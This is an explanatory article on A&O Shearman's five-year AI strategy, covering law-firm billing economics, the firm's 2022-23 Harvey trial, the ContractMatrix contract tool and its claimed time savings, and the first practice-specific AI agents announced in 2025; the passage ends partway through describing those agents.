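# A&amp;O Shearman's five-year, $1.1 billion AI strategy

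## The firm and how a large law firm earns its money

A&O Shearman is an international law firm headquartered in London. On 5 November 2026 it announced an artificial intelligence (AI) strategy that it values at $1.1 billion over five years. Most of that sum is the value of lawyers' time, because each practice must spend at least 3% of its time developing AI tools (Peacock, *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years*, 2026). A practice is a group of lawyers who work in one area of law, such as antitrust or leveraged finance.

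Large law firms routinely put a dollar value on employees' time and call it an investment, because of how they charge clients and pay their owners. This may look odd to people outside the profession.

### The merged firm

Allen & Overy, of London, and Shearman & Sterling, of New York, merged on 1 May 2024 to form A&O Shearman. Allen & Overy was one of the five firms in the "magic circle", the legal press's nickname for London's most prestigious commercial law firms. The others are Clifford Chance, Freshfields, Linklaters and Slaughter and May. Reporters now use the label for the merged firm too. Its clients are mostly large companies, banks and investment funds, which need advice on takeovers, loans, disputes and regulation. The firm says its work in the past year included the biotechnology company Genmab's $8 billion purchase of a rival and the contracts for Sizewell C, a £38 billion nuclear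 project.

Published counts of the firm's lawyers range from 3,105 to 4,000. The two firms had a combined 3,900 lawyers, 800 partners and 49 offices when they announced the merger in 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Legal giant makes €1.3 billion profit in first year* (2025). About 18 months after the merger, in A&O Shearman's *We're delivering on our ambition*, the firm's leaders spoke of 7,000 people, 4,000 of them lawyers, in nearly 50 offices. *List of largest law firms by revenue*, which follows an American trade ranking, gives the lower figure of 3,105 lawyers, alongside revenue that matches the firm's for the year to April 2025. Such rankings often count full-time equivalents and leave out trainees, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the firm's lawyers are still based outside the United States. Vault's *A&O Shearman*, a profile for job-seekers, lists about 650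 who report to a US office.

The number of partners, the senior lawyers who own the firm and share its profit, has fallen. In September 2024 the firm announced that it would cut a tenth of them by the following April. The ABA Journal's *In 'difficult but necessary step forward,' merged law firm trims 10%* reports that it also closed its Johannesburg office and its consulting business, which together affected about 115 positions. Other partners left by choice. The Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman posts flat revenue as PEP returns to pre-merger levels* describes a string of senior departures to American rivals, including Paul Weiss, Latham & Watkins and Sullivan & Cromwell. Legal Cheek's *A&O Shearman partners see pay climb to £2.2 million as revenue stalls* (2026) reports that the partnership shrank from around 740 to about 710 over the latest financial year, even though the firm promoted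 33 lawyers to partner and hired 24 more from elsewhere.

That year ended on 30 April 2026. The table compares the results with those A&O Shearman published for the previous year, its first as a merged firm.

| | Year to April 2025 | Year to April 2026 | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7bn (£2.9bn) | $3.7bn (£2.8bn) | flat |
| Profit before tax | $1.4bn (£1.1bn) | $1.6bn (£1.2bn) | up 14% |
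| Profit per equity partner | $2.6m (£2.0m) | $2.9m (£2.2m) | up 12% |

Revenue did not grow, so the extra profit came from lower costs. On these rounded figures, costs fell from about $2.3 billion to about $2.1 billion. Hervé Ekué, the global managing partner, credited more complex work from clients and "the way we have streamlined our operation", but the firm's statement does not break down the savings. The job losses in its London support departments, which affected up to 20 roles, came too late to contribute. They were announced on 7 May 2026, a week after the financial year closed, according to The Global Legal Post's *News About A&O Shearman*.

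Profit per equity partner is the firm's annual profit divided by the number of partners who own it, and the legal press follows it more closely than any other number. Dividing $1.6 billion by $2.9 million gives about 550 partners, well short of 710, although Legal Cheek notes that all of the firm's partners are equity partners. The growth rates are also inconsistent. The firm reported that revenue per partner rose 11.3%, which, with revenue flat, implies about a tenth fewer partners. Since total profit rose 14%, profit per partner should then have risen by more than a quarter, but the reported rise was 12%. The firm must be using different counts of partners, or different measures of profit, for different figures. The number is still useful as a guide to whether profit per partner is rising or falling.

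The latest figure also equals the £2.2 million that Allen & Overy's partners averaged in their last year before the merger. *A&O Partners Earned £2.2 Million Year Ahead of Shearman Merger* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reports that the earlier figure included some of the proceeds from selling aosphere, the firm's legal technology unit. Matching it without a similar sale is a somewhat stronger result than the comparison alone suggests.

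### From hours to profit

Most of the firm's fees still depend on time. A billable hour is an hour of work that a lawyer records and the firm can charge to a client. Each lawyer has an hourly rate, which rises with seniority. Partners' rates at the top London firms now routinely exceed £1,000, according to LawFuel's *The Largest UK Law Firms 2026*. Lawyers record their time by client and matter in short units, often six minutes. At the end of the month or the deal, a partner reviews the total, removes time the client is unlikely to accept, applies any discount and sends the bill.

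Associates rank below partners. They are qualified lawyers who draw a salary and own no share of the firm. Large firms usually set them an annual target of billable hours, which varies by firm and country but is commonly between 1,500 and 2,000. A target of 1,600 requires about 35 billable hours a week over 46 working weeks, on top of time spent on training, administration and pitches for new work. Bonuses and promotion often depend on the target, so associates have a personal reason to prefer work that counts towards it.

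Much of the partners' income comes from the difference between what associates bring in and what they cost. Suppose that a newly qualified associate bills 1,600 hours at £400 an hour and the firm collects 90% of the total, or £576,000. Canadian Lawyer's *US firms muscle Magic Circle firms off list of London's highest-earning firms* reports that magic circle firms pay such a lawyer £150,000. After another £200,000 for office space, support staff, insurance and software, £226,000 remains for the partners. Apart from the salary, these are round numbers for illustration. A&O Shearman has between three and five non-partner lawyers for each partner, depending on the count. Four associates like this one would add about £900,000 a year to a partner's share of the profit. The partner's own work might add £700,000, based on 1,000 hours at £1,000 an hour with the same collection rate and overheads,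 so more than half of the partner's income in this example would come from the associates' work.

A&O Shearman has no outside shareholders, so its partners share whatever is left after costs, from a single worldwide profit pool. When the firm makes a long-term investment, the money it spends or fails to earn this year comes out of the current partners' income, while some of the benefit will go to people who have not yet become partners. If profit per equity partner slips for long, even for good reasons, rivals can more easily hire away the firm's best-paid lawyers. Canadian Lawyer puts average partner payouts at more than £8 million at Kirkland & Ellis, the Chicago firm with the highest revenue in the world, and at about £2 million at A&O Shearman and its nearest London rivals.

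Some work carries a fixed fee, which the firm and client agree for the whole job, however many hours it takes. If the firm quotes £40,000 for a set of loan documents, it earns £500 an hour if its lawyers need 80 hours and about £333 if they need 120. The client knows the cost in advance, while the firm bears the risk of a slow job and gains from a quick one. Tools that speed up legal work therefore matter a great deal to the choice between fixed fees and hourly billing. Lawyers usually still record their hours under a fixed fee so that the firm can tell whether it priced the job well. LawFuel reported in *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) that the firm's income from fixed fees has risen 15% in two years, partly because of AI. Fixed fees provide less than half of the firm's income, but the growth rate doesn't show the exact share.

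A law firm therefore treats unbilled time as a cost. Salaries, rent and insurance stay the same whether an associate spends the afternoon on a client's merger or on an internal project. If the associate in the example moves 50 hours from client work to something else, the firm loses £18,000 in fees and saves almost nothing, so nearly the whole amount comes off the partners' profit. The firm is giving up income rather than paying money out, which economists call an opportunity cost. LawFuel likewise describes the time that A&O Shearman's lawyers will give to AI as revenue forgone.

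The firm loses the full £18,000 only if a client would have bought those 50 hours. That is a fair assumption in a practice with more work than its lawyers can handle. The firm loses much less if the associate is short of work in a quiet month, or makes up the hours in the evening, though the associate then loses free time. Hourly rates therefore give roughly an upper limit on the fees a firm loses to internal work.

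Law firms have always spent some time on work they don't bill for. Lawyers train juniors, pitch for clients and advise charities for free. In the year to April 2025, A&O Shearman recorded almost 120,000 hours of such free work, or about 30 per lawyer if the firm has 4,000 lawyers. Lawyers also write precedents, which here means model documents and clauses that the firm reuses in drafting, not court decisions. An hour spent on a good precedent brings in no fee that day but may save time on hundreds of later contracts. Building AI tools has much the same economics, and precedents are one of the main materials used to build them.

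### What a language model does with a legal document

The tools are built on large language models, which are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a request. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, usually a word or part of one, and a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including contracts and judgments. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems.

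Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a 60-page supply contract limits the supplier's liability. The software converts the contract into plain text, adds the lawyer's question and feeds both to the model. The model uses all of that text to calculate the probability of each possible next fragment of an answer. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. The same process can produce a summary, a comparison of two drafts, a list of missing clauses or a new clause in the style of the existing ones. It can handle wording that a simple keyword search would miss, such as a limit on liability that never uses the word "liability".

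The same procedure also explains hallucination, the best-known fault of these systems, in which a language model presents a false statement or an invented source as fact. Court citations follow a regular form, with two parties, a year, a series of reports and a page number, so a model that has processed thousands of them can compose one that looks perfect but refers to no real case. Producing a probable sentence does not in itself involve checking it against a register of real cases. The wording gives little warning, because the model writes false answers as fluently as true ones. In a contract review, the error may be harder to notice. For example, the model may give a notice period of 30 days where the contract has 60, because 30 is more common.

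Developers reduce the risk by tying the answer to chosen documents, a technique called grounding. A law firm might supply its approved precedents and a playbook, which sets out the positions a reviewer should accept, change or refuse in a contract. When a lawyer asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passages. The software adds them to the request, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite the passage behind each point. If a playbook requires that a supplier's liability be no lower than one year's fees, for example, the model receives both that rule and the contract clause, and the lawyer can open the cited passages and compare them. A&O Shearman's contract software, ContractMatrix, has had a function of this type since July 2025. According to the firm's *AI leadership practicing what we preach*, users can bring documents into line with playbooks they have set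 beforehand.

Grounded answers can still be wrong in several ways. The search may find the clause that caps liability but miss the schedule, 40 pages later, that lifts the cap for data breaches. The model may cite a real passage that does not support its claim, which is harder to catch than an invented case because the passage exists. Where the chosen documents do not address a point, the model may fill the gap with whatever is usual in contracts of that kind. An answer based on a precedent that nobody has updated since the law changed will be wrong even if it reflects the precedent accurately. A better model would not fix this last problem, because the fault is in the firm's own materials.

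The firm's stated safeguard is that qualified lawyers remain responsible for all of its legal advice, whatever part AI played in it, according to Chronicle.lu's *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (2026). Microsoft's *How A&O Shearman is reshaping law with trailblazing AI tool*, a supplier's account of its own customer, also states that an expert always checks what ContractMatrix produces. This checking also takes time from lawyers who have hourly rates.

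## 2022 to early 2023: the Harvey trial and its release to the whole firm

Allen & Overy, the London firm in the later merger, began testing a language model on its own work in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tool came from Harvey, a legal AI company then only a few months old. Its founders were Winston Weinberg, who had spent a year as a litigator at a large American firm, and Gabriel Pereyra, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and Meta.

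The two had started with a small experiment. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 model answer landlord and tenant questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit, then showed the answers to lawyers. Weinberg told OpenAI that the lawyers would have sent 86 of the 100 answers to a client without editing. Tenants' questions are very different from the work on a cross-border merger, but the result was good enough to attract investment. In Sequoia Capital's *How AI Breakout Harvey is Transforming Legal Services, with CEO Winston Weinberg*, an interview with one of Harvey's investors, Weinberg recalled emailing early results to OpenAI's general counsel without an introduction. OpenAI's startup fund later led a $5 million funding round.

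David Wakeling led the project at Allen & Overy. He was a partner who ran the Markets Innovation Group, the firm's team of lawyers, developers and technologists. According to the ABA Journal's *Law firms moving quickly on AI weigh benefits with risks and unknowns*, Wakeling first tried Harvey in the fall of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was released on 30 November, so he probably tried Harvey in or around September. Wakeling had worked with legal technology for 15 years and said it was the first time that "the hair stood up on the back of my neck".

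### From a closed test to 3,500 lawyers

The firm began with a sandbox, a closed setting in which a small group of lawyers could use Harvey under supervision. In Partnership on AI's *Shaping the Future of AI Policy*, a 2024 interview, Wakeling said that during this stage the team identified uses and risks, set up governance and a way for testers to report back, and checked the tool's security and its fit with the firm's other systems. The firm has not published how many lawyers took part or how long this stage lasted.

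On 15 February 2023 Allen & Overy announced that it was integrating Harvey into its practice in all 43 offices. A&O Shearman's *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023) dates the start of the pre-release trial to November 2022. The firm reported that by the end of the trial around 3,500 of its lawyers had asked Harvey about 40,000 questions for their daily client work.

The firm's later accounts differ on when the trial became a full rollout. Wakeling told Partnership on AI that the firm introduced generative AI "at enterprise level" in December 2022, and Harvey's customer story about the firm gives the same month. Allen & Overy's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the firm's old website, gives February 2023. A&O Shearman's *Tracking the Use of Generative AI in the Legal Profession* gives November 2022.

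These dates probably refer to different steps. The beta started in November, most lawyers gained access from about December while the trial was still running, and the firm formally adopted the tool in February. Thousands of lawyers could not have used Harvey by mid-February if only the sandbox group had access until then. But the December date comes from accounts written in 2024 or later, and *Are we entering a new era of AI lawyers?*, an article by Wakefield in the solicitors' regulator's magazine, treated everything before February as testing.

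The 3,500 lawyers asked 40,000 questions, or about 11 each. That is about one a week if most of them had access from early December. Use was uneven. In LawSites' *As Allen & Overy Deploys GPT-Based Legal App Harvey Firmwide* (2023), Pereyra said that almost a quarter of the firm used Harvey daily and about 80% monthly. If a quarter of the lawyers had each asked just one question every working day, they would have reached 40,000 in about nine weeks, leaving almost no questions for anyone else, so daily use probably reached that level only towards the end of the trial.

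Even the figure of 3,500 may not be the number of people who used the tool. The Financial Times, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Major international law firm is using an A.I. chatbot to help lawyers*, gave it as the number who could use it.

These figures measure only how much lawyers used Harvey. A lawyer who rephrases a question three times because the answers are poor adds as much to the total as one who gets three good answers. The firm published no error rate, record of time spent, or comparison with lawyers doing the same work without Harvey.

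Wakeling estimated the time saved at "a couple hours a week-plus" for each person in Asian Legal Business' *OpenAI-backed startup brings chatbot technology to first major law firm*, a reprinted Reuters report. At one question a week, every question would have had to save about two hours. That is possible for the first draft of a research memo but unlikely for a short email, so the estimate makes more sense as a description of heavy users or a forecast. Harvey later claimed a similar saving of two to three hours a week.

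### What Harvey was and what lawyers asked it

Harvey was an OpenAI model adapted for legal work. Its founders told LawSites that it was trained in three layers. OpenAI trained the base model on general text from the internet. Harvey then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. It used case law and legal reference works first, then a firm's own documents and templates. Pereyra compared the layers to school, law school and a new associate's first months at a firm.

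Weinberg later played down the middle layer. He told Sequoia Capital that training a model on every legal document does not teach it to practise law, because most of the steps lawyers follow in a complex deal are not written down online. By then Harvey was hiring lawyers to write down those steps.

Accounts differ on which OpenAI model the firm was using. LawSites and the Law Gazette both named GPT-3 in February 2023, while the release now on the firm's website includes the words "based on GPT-4". The copy in Legal IT Professionals' *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with AI chatbot platform Harvey* lacks those words, so the firm may have added them later. They could still be right, because although OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, it often gave Harvey models to test, and at least one journalist who covered the launch already understood the model to be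 GPT-4. The trial may well have used both models.

Lawyers used Harvey mainly for background research and first drafts. Legal IT Insider's *Allen & Overy breaks the internet (and new ground) with co-pilot Harvey* includes sample requests provided by the firm. One was for an outline for a five-slide presentation to an Indian bank on the European Union's market abuse rules. Another was for an email to a private equity client on how Delaware and New York law differ on a "material adverse effect", a change serious enough to let a buyer out of a deal. Harvey could also work in many languages, which was useful to a firm with most of its offices outside Britain and the United States.

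None of the sample requests includes a client's confidential documents. That may explain how the firm could report 40,000 questions about client work while a spokesperson told Legal IT Insider that Harvey would not touch client data "until we know it is safe to do so". A lawyer can ask about Delaware law for a client's deal without naming the client or uploading the contract. Because of this restriction, the trial offered little evidence on contract review, where the tool has to read the client's own documents.

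### The rules for using it

Every lawyer who used Harvey had to check its output. Wakeling told the ABA Journal that this applied from the most junior lawyer to the most senior, and that if you skipped the check you "could embarrass yourself". Karen Buzard, a partner in New York, added that lawyers saw "rules of use" before they could enter the platform, and that the firm ran a training and verification programme. At the launch in February, however, a spokesperson had told Legal IT Insider that people needed no training, only a short list of parameters and tips.

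Other firms controlled access more tightly. Wakefield reported that Baker McKenzie made staff ask permission before using any generative AI system and recorded what they wanted it for, and that Mishcon de Reya, a London firm, barred staff from using ChatGPT, partly because of data protection concerns. Allen & Overy instead vetted one product and opened it to everyone. That gave lawyers an approved alternative to public chatbots, but the firm had to rely on thousands of people to check their own work.

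Harvey's founders were also counting on those checks. Weinberg told Sequoia Capital that in a law firm a junior associate's draft goes to a second-year lawyer, then perhaps to a fifth-year, and finally to a partner. A law firm can therefore tolerate a less accurate tool for first drafts than a company's legal department can, since fewer people review the work in a legal department. This was one reason Harvey sold to large law firms first.

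Alex Hamilton, who runs the law firm Radiant Law, doubted that review would catch enough mistakes. Hamilton told Legal IT Insider that people are bad at checking things that look fine and at noticing what is missing. The technology investor Zach Abramowitz replied that junior lawyers already miss things every day and would now miss fewer. The trial did not measure how often lawyers made mistakes with or without Harvey, so it could not show who was right.

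The firm and Harvey were more confident about accuracy than the evidence justified. The firm's spokesperson argued that hallucination was "inherently less of an issue" in law than in other fields because of the kind of questions lawyers ask. Within weeks, a lawyer in New York had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT was a general chatbot, unlike Harvey, but the case showed that asking a legal question does not prevent hallucination. Pereyra told LawSites that in contract review Harvey had cut hallucinations "basically to zero" and made fewer errors than a contract attorney. Harvey published no test to support this claim and was not yet demonstrating the product in public. Global Legal Post's *Allen & Overy integrates ChatGPT-style chatbot to boost legal work* noted that the product carried a disclaimer that it could hallucinate.

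### Clients, competitors and sceptics

The firm had not told its clients about the trial. *A major international law firm is using an A.I. chatbot to help* (Morris, 2023) repeated this from the Financial Times, and it became one of the main criticisms of the launch. The firm answered that it talked to clients regularly but did not formally consult them about new internal tools. If Harvey really received no client data, the risk to confidentiality was small. But clients might also want to know how their lawyers prepare the advice they pay for, which the firm's answer did not address.

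The technology chief of another British firm told Legal IT Insider that law firms were giving away their competitive edge by helping to train a product that would one day compete with them. Harvey's founders said that a model trained on one firm's material would stay with that firm. This would protect the firm's documents, but Harvey could still learn which features lawyers want and sell them to everybody else, including the firm's clients.

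Aron Solomon, a legal analyst who had once run a programme for legal technology startups, thought the launch was overblown and argued that Harvey was relying on rival firms' fear of missing out (*Will artificial intelligence replace your lawyer–and will its name be Harvey?*, 2023). He also argued that many of the partners who own law firms are close to retirement and are very hard to persuade to put profits back into technology. He expected rich firms to use AI to increase their profits without changing how they do business. The strategy that A&O Shearman announced in 2026 requires from its partners the kind of sacrifice he thought they would refuse, though mostly in lawyers' time.

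### Jobs, hours and bills

Allen & Overy said in February 2023 that Harvey would not replace any of its staff or reduce its billable hours. Morris reported that it would not save clients money in the near future either, although savings might come as the technology improved. Wakeling told the Financial Times, "It's not a cost-cutting exercise."

In other statements, however, the firm predicted savings. Its release promised clients "more cost-effective solutions", and a spokesman told Legal Futures' *Ask me anything* that saving each lawyer a few hours a week would add up to a significant cost saving across such a large firm. Yet LawFuel's *Allen & Overy Introduce ‘Harvey’, Their AI Chatbot* reported that the firm expected no savings for itself or its clients until later versions.

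All of this is hard to reconcile. If Harvey cuts the time for a research memo from eight hours to six, a client who pays by the hour should pay for two fewer hours. The client's bill stays the same only if the lawyer spends those two hours improving the memo or the firm raises its rates. To keep the firm's total billable hours the same, the lawyer has to fill the gap with other chargeable work. The firm did not say which of these it expected. Perhaps it thought the effect would be too small to notice, which would be reasonable at one question a week.

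### How far the firm was first

Some of Allen & Overy's claims to be first are better supported than others. The narrowest is that it was the first law firm to partner with Harvey. Pereyra confirmed this to Reuters, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Harvey* calls the firm the "first announced enterprise customer". The word "announced" matters because Legal IT Insider reported that Harvey had been working with several law firms in beta. The release's headline called the deal an "exclusive launch partnership", but on the day it was issued the founders told LawSites that other firms were preparing to deploy the product.

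The firm also said it was the first law firm to use generative AI based on OpenAI's GPT models, a claim that LawSites said "appears to be true". It is plausible that the firm was the first large one to use such a tool in every office, but it is harder to establish that it was the first law firm of any size to use one. Reuters noted that several legal technology companies had released generative AI products in the preceding months. Some small law firms may have used these products without announcing it.

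The broadest and weakest claim is in A&O Shearman's current biography of partner David Wakeling, which describes the firm as the first "globally" to deploy generative AI at enterprise level, without limiting the claim to law firms. Press coverage from February 2023 does not support this. Global Legal Post called Allen & Overy only the first of the UK's magic circle firms to use this kind of AI across its network on active cases.

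Allen & Overy was early to adopt generative AI. When Thomson Reuters surveyed mid-sized and large law firms in April 2023, only 3% said they were using it and 60% had no plans to, according to the ABA Journal. But any rival could buy Harvey too. The accountancy firm PwC signed up in March 2023, and Sequoia Capital soon said more than 15,000 law firms were on Harvey's waiting list.

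## 2023 to 2024: ContractMatrix and the sale of software to clients

Rival firms could also buy Harvey, so using it gave Allen & Overy only a short lead. On 21 December 2023 the firm launched its own product, ContractMatrix, which helps lawyers draft, review and negotiate contracts. It built the software with Harvey and Microsoft, and intended from the start to sell it as well as use it.

### From a general assistant to a contract tool

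Contracts are a very large part of the firm's business. According to Harvey's customer story, the firm had found that drafting, summarising, comparing clauses and searching for precedents took up a disproportionate amount of lawyers' time. A lawyer may do all four while negotiating a single contract.

Contract work also suits a language model. Large firms reuse standard wording, so a lawyer can compare a new loan agreement with dozens of earlier ones. Developers therefore know in advance which documents the answers should rest on, whereas a general assistant that is asked about Indian banks one minute and Delaware law the next has no such fixed set. The result is an edited contract, which lawyers already know how to check. Wakeling, who led the project, told Microsoft that ContractMatrix was "designed for a specific function".

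Wakeling also gave a commercial reason, telling the Financial Times that the aim was to "disrupt the legal market before someone disrupts us" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Law Firm Allen & Overy Debuts AI Contract Negotiation Tool*).

Wakeling's Markets Innovation Group, which had also chosen Harvey, built ContractMatrix. The firm had sold digital products before. MarginMatrix, a joint venture with the accountancy firm Deloitte, helped several global banks negotiate thousands of contracts, according to A&O Shearman. IBORMatrix dealt with the end of LIBOR, an interest rate used in loans and derivatives worldwide, and BrexitMatrix dealt with Britain's departure from the European Union. Those products were built for particular regulatory changes, whereas the firm designed ContractMatrix for any type of contract, including drafts written by the other side.

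The firm had also sold subscriptions to legal and compliance data for years through aosphere. Legal IT Insider's *A&O launches contract drafting & review tool* reports that in October 2023 the firm announced the sale of aosphere to Inflexion, a private equity company, but kept a significant minority stake. The firm launched ContractMatrix two months later.

ContractMatrix runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A&O Shearman describes itself as the first law firm in the world to develop an AI tool with Microsoft. Microsoft calls the firm only "one of the first" to build a tool on Azure. Both claims could be true, because a firm can build a tool on Azure without Microsoft helping to design it.

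### How a contract review works

Suppose the firm acts for a bank, and the borrower's lawyers return a draft loan agreement. The draft gives the borrower 30 days to fix a breach before the bank can demand repayment, and the bank wants a shorter period. An associate opens the draft in ContractMatrix, using either the Microsoft Word add-in or the web version.

The associate first chooses a "bench", the firm's name for a library of approved precedents, past deals and policies. Legaltech Hub's software directory entry, *ContractMatrix by A&O Shearman LLP*, says users can set up separate benches for different types of contract, so that the tool compares a loan with other loans. Patrick Mischo, who headed the Luxembourg office, told Delano that the firm's lawyers had used these collections before and that "now they're in the system".

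Next, the associate can search the bench for clauses on the same subject. The search might show that the bank accepted 10 days in three recent loans and 15 in a fourth. These clauses come from actual deals, so reading them can help in the negotiation even if the model drafts nothing. Mischo expected lawyers to use the tool to spot market trends in this way.

The associate then asks for a change. Mischo's example was making a clause a little more "lender friendly", meaning more protective of the bank. The software sends the request to a language model, with the clause and relevant material from the bench. It can reach a model through Harvey's API, a connection that lets one program use another, or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Both routes used OpenAI's technology, because Harvey relied on OpenAI's models. The firm also planned to tune models for individual clients.

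The model might return a clause that cuts the period to 10 days and adds a duty to report any breach within two days. ContractMatrix shows the proposals as tracked changes, which lawyers already use to negotiate. The associate might accept the 10 days but reject the reporting duty, because the bank needs the borrower's agreement this week and doesn't want another argument. The associate then sends the edited draft back to the borrower's lawyers and can repeat the process when they reply.

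Tracked changes make a bad insertion easy to see, but a dangerous clause that the model leaves alone looks the same as a harmless one. Alex Hamilton of Radiant Law had raised the same problem about Harvey. In 2023 a lawyer could ask the model about the whole contract, but had to think of the question first. The firm did not add Analyze, a module that checks an entire contract against a playbook, until 2025.

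Mischo told Delano that the tool could hallucinate and was "not on autopilot". In February the firm's spokesperson had played down the risk of hallucination.

The firm had kept client data out of Harvey during the trial, but ContractMatrix had to process the text of clients' contracts to review them. Mischo said the firm ran tests to check that data stayed protected, and that outside assessors had compared the product's security with the firm's standards. Microsoft said the software also had built-in restrictions for highly sensitive subjects, such as vulnerable groups.

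### The claim of seven hours saved

The firm's best-known claim for ContractMatrix is that it cuts the time spent on a contract by about seven hours, or 30%. The claim became broader as others repeated it. At the launch, Allen & Overy's *A&O launches SaaS partnership with Microsoft and Harvey* (2023) put the saving at around seven hours "in some cases" when negotiating a contract. Bloomberg Law's *Allen & Overy Develops AI Contract Tool for Clients, Market* (2023) reported it as up to seven hours. McNamee's *Allen & Overy launches AI contract drafting tool* dropped the qualification and gave approximately seven hours per negotiation.

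By May 2024 Microsoft put the saving at seven hours on the average contract review, and had added a 30% figure. Hickman's *A&O Shearman improves efficiency using new AI tool built on Microsoft Azure* then applied the 30% to the whole law firm. The London Futurists podcast episode *Gen AI cuts costs by 30%* presented it as a cut in costs, although the episode's notes describe an estimated saving of up to seven hours on the average review. Harvey's version is "up to an estimated 7 hours on average", which combines a maximum with an average.

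The firm may have measured the average after the launch and found that it matched the earlier figure for some cases. It seems more likely that suppliers and journalists repeated a single early estimate without its qualifications.

If the seven hours saved are 30% of the original review time, the average review took about 23 hours without the tool and takes about 16 with it. Harvey's customer story supports this reading, since it describes a 30% cut in review time. If "efficiency gain" instead means that lawyers complete 30% more reviews in the same hours, the original average would be about 30 hours.

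Either figure is far too high for a single reading of a short contract. A lawyer who needs an hour to check a simple confidentiality agreement cannot save seven hours on it. An average of 23 hours is plausible for long agreements, or for a whole negotiation over several drafts. The firm originally referred to negotiating a contract, while later accounts refer to reviewing one. If the figure covers a whole negotiation, the saving on each draft is much smaller.

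The total time saved also depends on how often lawyers do such long reviews. A lawyer who did one a week for 46 weeks would save 322 hours a year, a fifth of a 1,600-hour annual target. A lawyer who did one a month would save 84 hours. The firm has not said how many reviews its lawyers do.

A&O Shearman has not published its method, so readers cannot tell which contracts it counted, whether it timed lawyers or asked them to estimate, or whether the 16 hours include checking the model's suggestions. A convincing test would give similar contracts to lawyers with and without the tool, time them until the final check, and have other lawyers look for mistakes without knowing who had used it. The firm sells the product, and its two main suppliers also gained from repeating the claim. The figure is best treated as the firm's estimate for substantial contracts.

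More than 1,000 of the firm's lawyers were using ContractMatrix at its launch, and many had helped to test it. Microsoft reported 1,900 users in May 2024, shortly after the merger. In September A&O Shearman reported 2,000 staff users, half the number then using Harvey. A lower number makes sense for a specialised product, since many lawyers in areas such as litigation seldom negotiate contracts. Harvey's customer story states that around 2,000 lawyers used ContractMatrix daily, but the firm's announcement gave only the number of users.

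### Selling software instead of hours

The firm offered ContractMatrix to clients as software as a service, meaning customers pay to use a program that the supplier runs and updates over the internet. Five large clients had agreed terms before the launch and were due to start in January 2024. The firm also planned to offer ContractMatrix to the clients it would gain from Shearman & Sterling.

By May 2024, ContractMatrix was live on Azure Marketplace and AppSource, Microsoft's online shops for business software. This let the firm reach companies that had never hired it as a legal adviser. Many of its clients already used Microsoft products, which made the tool easier to install. The *ContractMatrix* listing on Microsoft Marketplace names the law firm as the seller but shows no price.

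By September, customers included life sciences companies, banks and other financial institutions, sovereign wealth funds, manufacturers and technology companies. Wakeling told Microsoft that hundreds of potential customers were in discussions, but the firm didn't say how many had signed after the first five. Legaltech Hub lists law firms with at least 100 lawyers as ContractMatrix's target audience, so the firm may have hoped to sell to competitors too.

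The best-known early users were two Dutch companies, ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Philips, which makes medical equipment. The Financial Times commended them for using ContractMatrix to negotiate what A&O Shearman's announcement called the "world's first 100% AI-generated contract". Legal IT Professionals' *ASML's Douwe Groenevelt to Deliver Keynote at Lexpo'25* dates the signing to 2023, before the first client licences were due to begin, so the two companies probably had early access. Two large companies were therefore willing to sign a contract written with the tool, but it is hard to judge how much work the tool can take over without knowing how long or difficult the contract was, or what changes their lawyers asked for.

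A client that licenses ContractMatrix uses the software with its own precedents and templates. A&O Shearman provides training, advice and help with setup, but the client doesn't get access to all the model contracts that the firm's lawyers use. A company with well-kept templates should get more from the product than one whose contracts are scattered across old emails.

The client's own lawyers also become responsible for checking the results, and they have fewer layers of review than a law firm, as Harvey's Weinberg had pointed out. Good precedents and tracked changes make missed mistakes less likely, but a small legal team may have nobody to do a second check.

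Licence income can grow with fewer extra staff than fees for advice. The associate in the earlier example left £226,000 a year for the partners after costs. To double that, the firm needs roughly twice as many billable hours, and so probably a second associate. Suppose a client pays £100,000 a year for software, and hosting, use of the models and customer support cost the firm £40,000. The firm doesn't publish its prices, so these figures are invented. Four such licences would leave £240,000 a year, slightly more than the associate did. Forty would leave £2.4 million without requiring anything like forty times as many staff as one.

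That money first has to repay the cost of building the product, including the time of lawyers who could have been working for clients. This may take years or never happen, whereas a partner can bill for advice as soon as the work begins. The firm also has to maintain the product as laws and models change. Because ContractMatrix relied on Harvey and Microsoft, part of each licence fee probably went to suppliers that were also free to sell AI tools to the firm's competitors and clients.

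Licences can also reduce the firm's other income, because a bank that reviews more contracts itself may send fewer to outside lawyers. PYMNTS noted the Financial Times's warning that generative AI could reduce law firms' revenue by cutting billable hours and entry-level work. Wakeling implied in his remark about disruption that the firm would lose some of this work anyway. If so, a licence at least lets it keep part of the income. This reasoning is stronger for routine contracts, which a client could handle with a competitor's software, than for a complex takeover, where the client would still want the firm's advice.

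## 2025 to mid-2026: agents and tools for single areas of law

ContractMatrix was designed for any kind of contract, but the four tools that A&O Shearman and Harvey announced in April 2025 had much narrower purposes. Each was built around the expertise of one group of the firm's lawyers. The firm's 3% rule rests on a general lesson it later drew from this kind of work. After testing different approaches for four years, the firm concluded that AI has the most effect when legal teams put their own expertise into a system that can be used throughout their area of law, according to *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools* (Harris-Davison, 2026).

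### Four agents for senior lawyers' work

The four tools covered antitrust filing analysis, cybersecurity, loan review and fund formation (setting up investment funds). The firm called them agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out a task in several steps. Unlike a chat assistant, which answers one request and waits for the next, an agent uses the result of one step in another and combines the results into a finished document. Senior lawyers designed the tools with Harvey and with Wakeling's team, which had 30 people according to Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools*.

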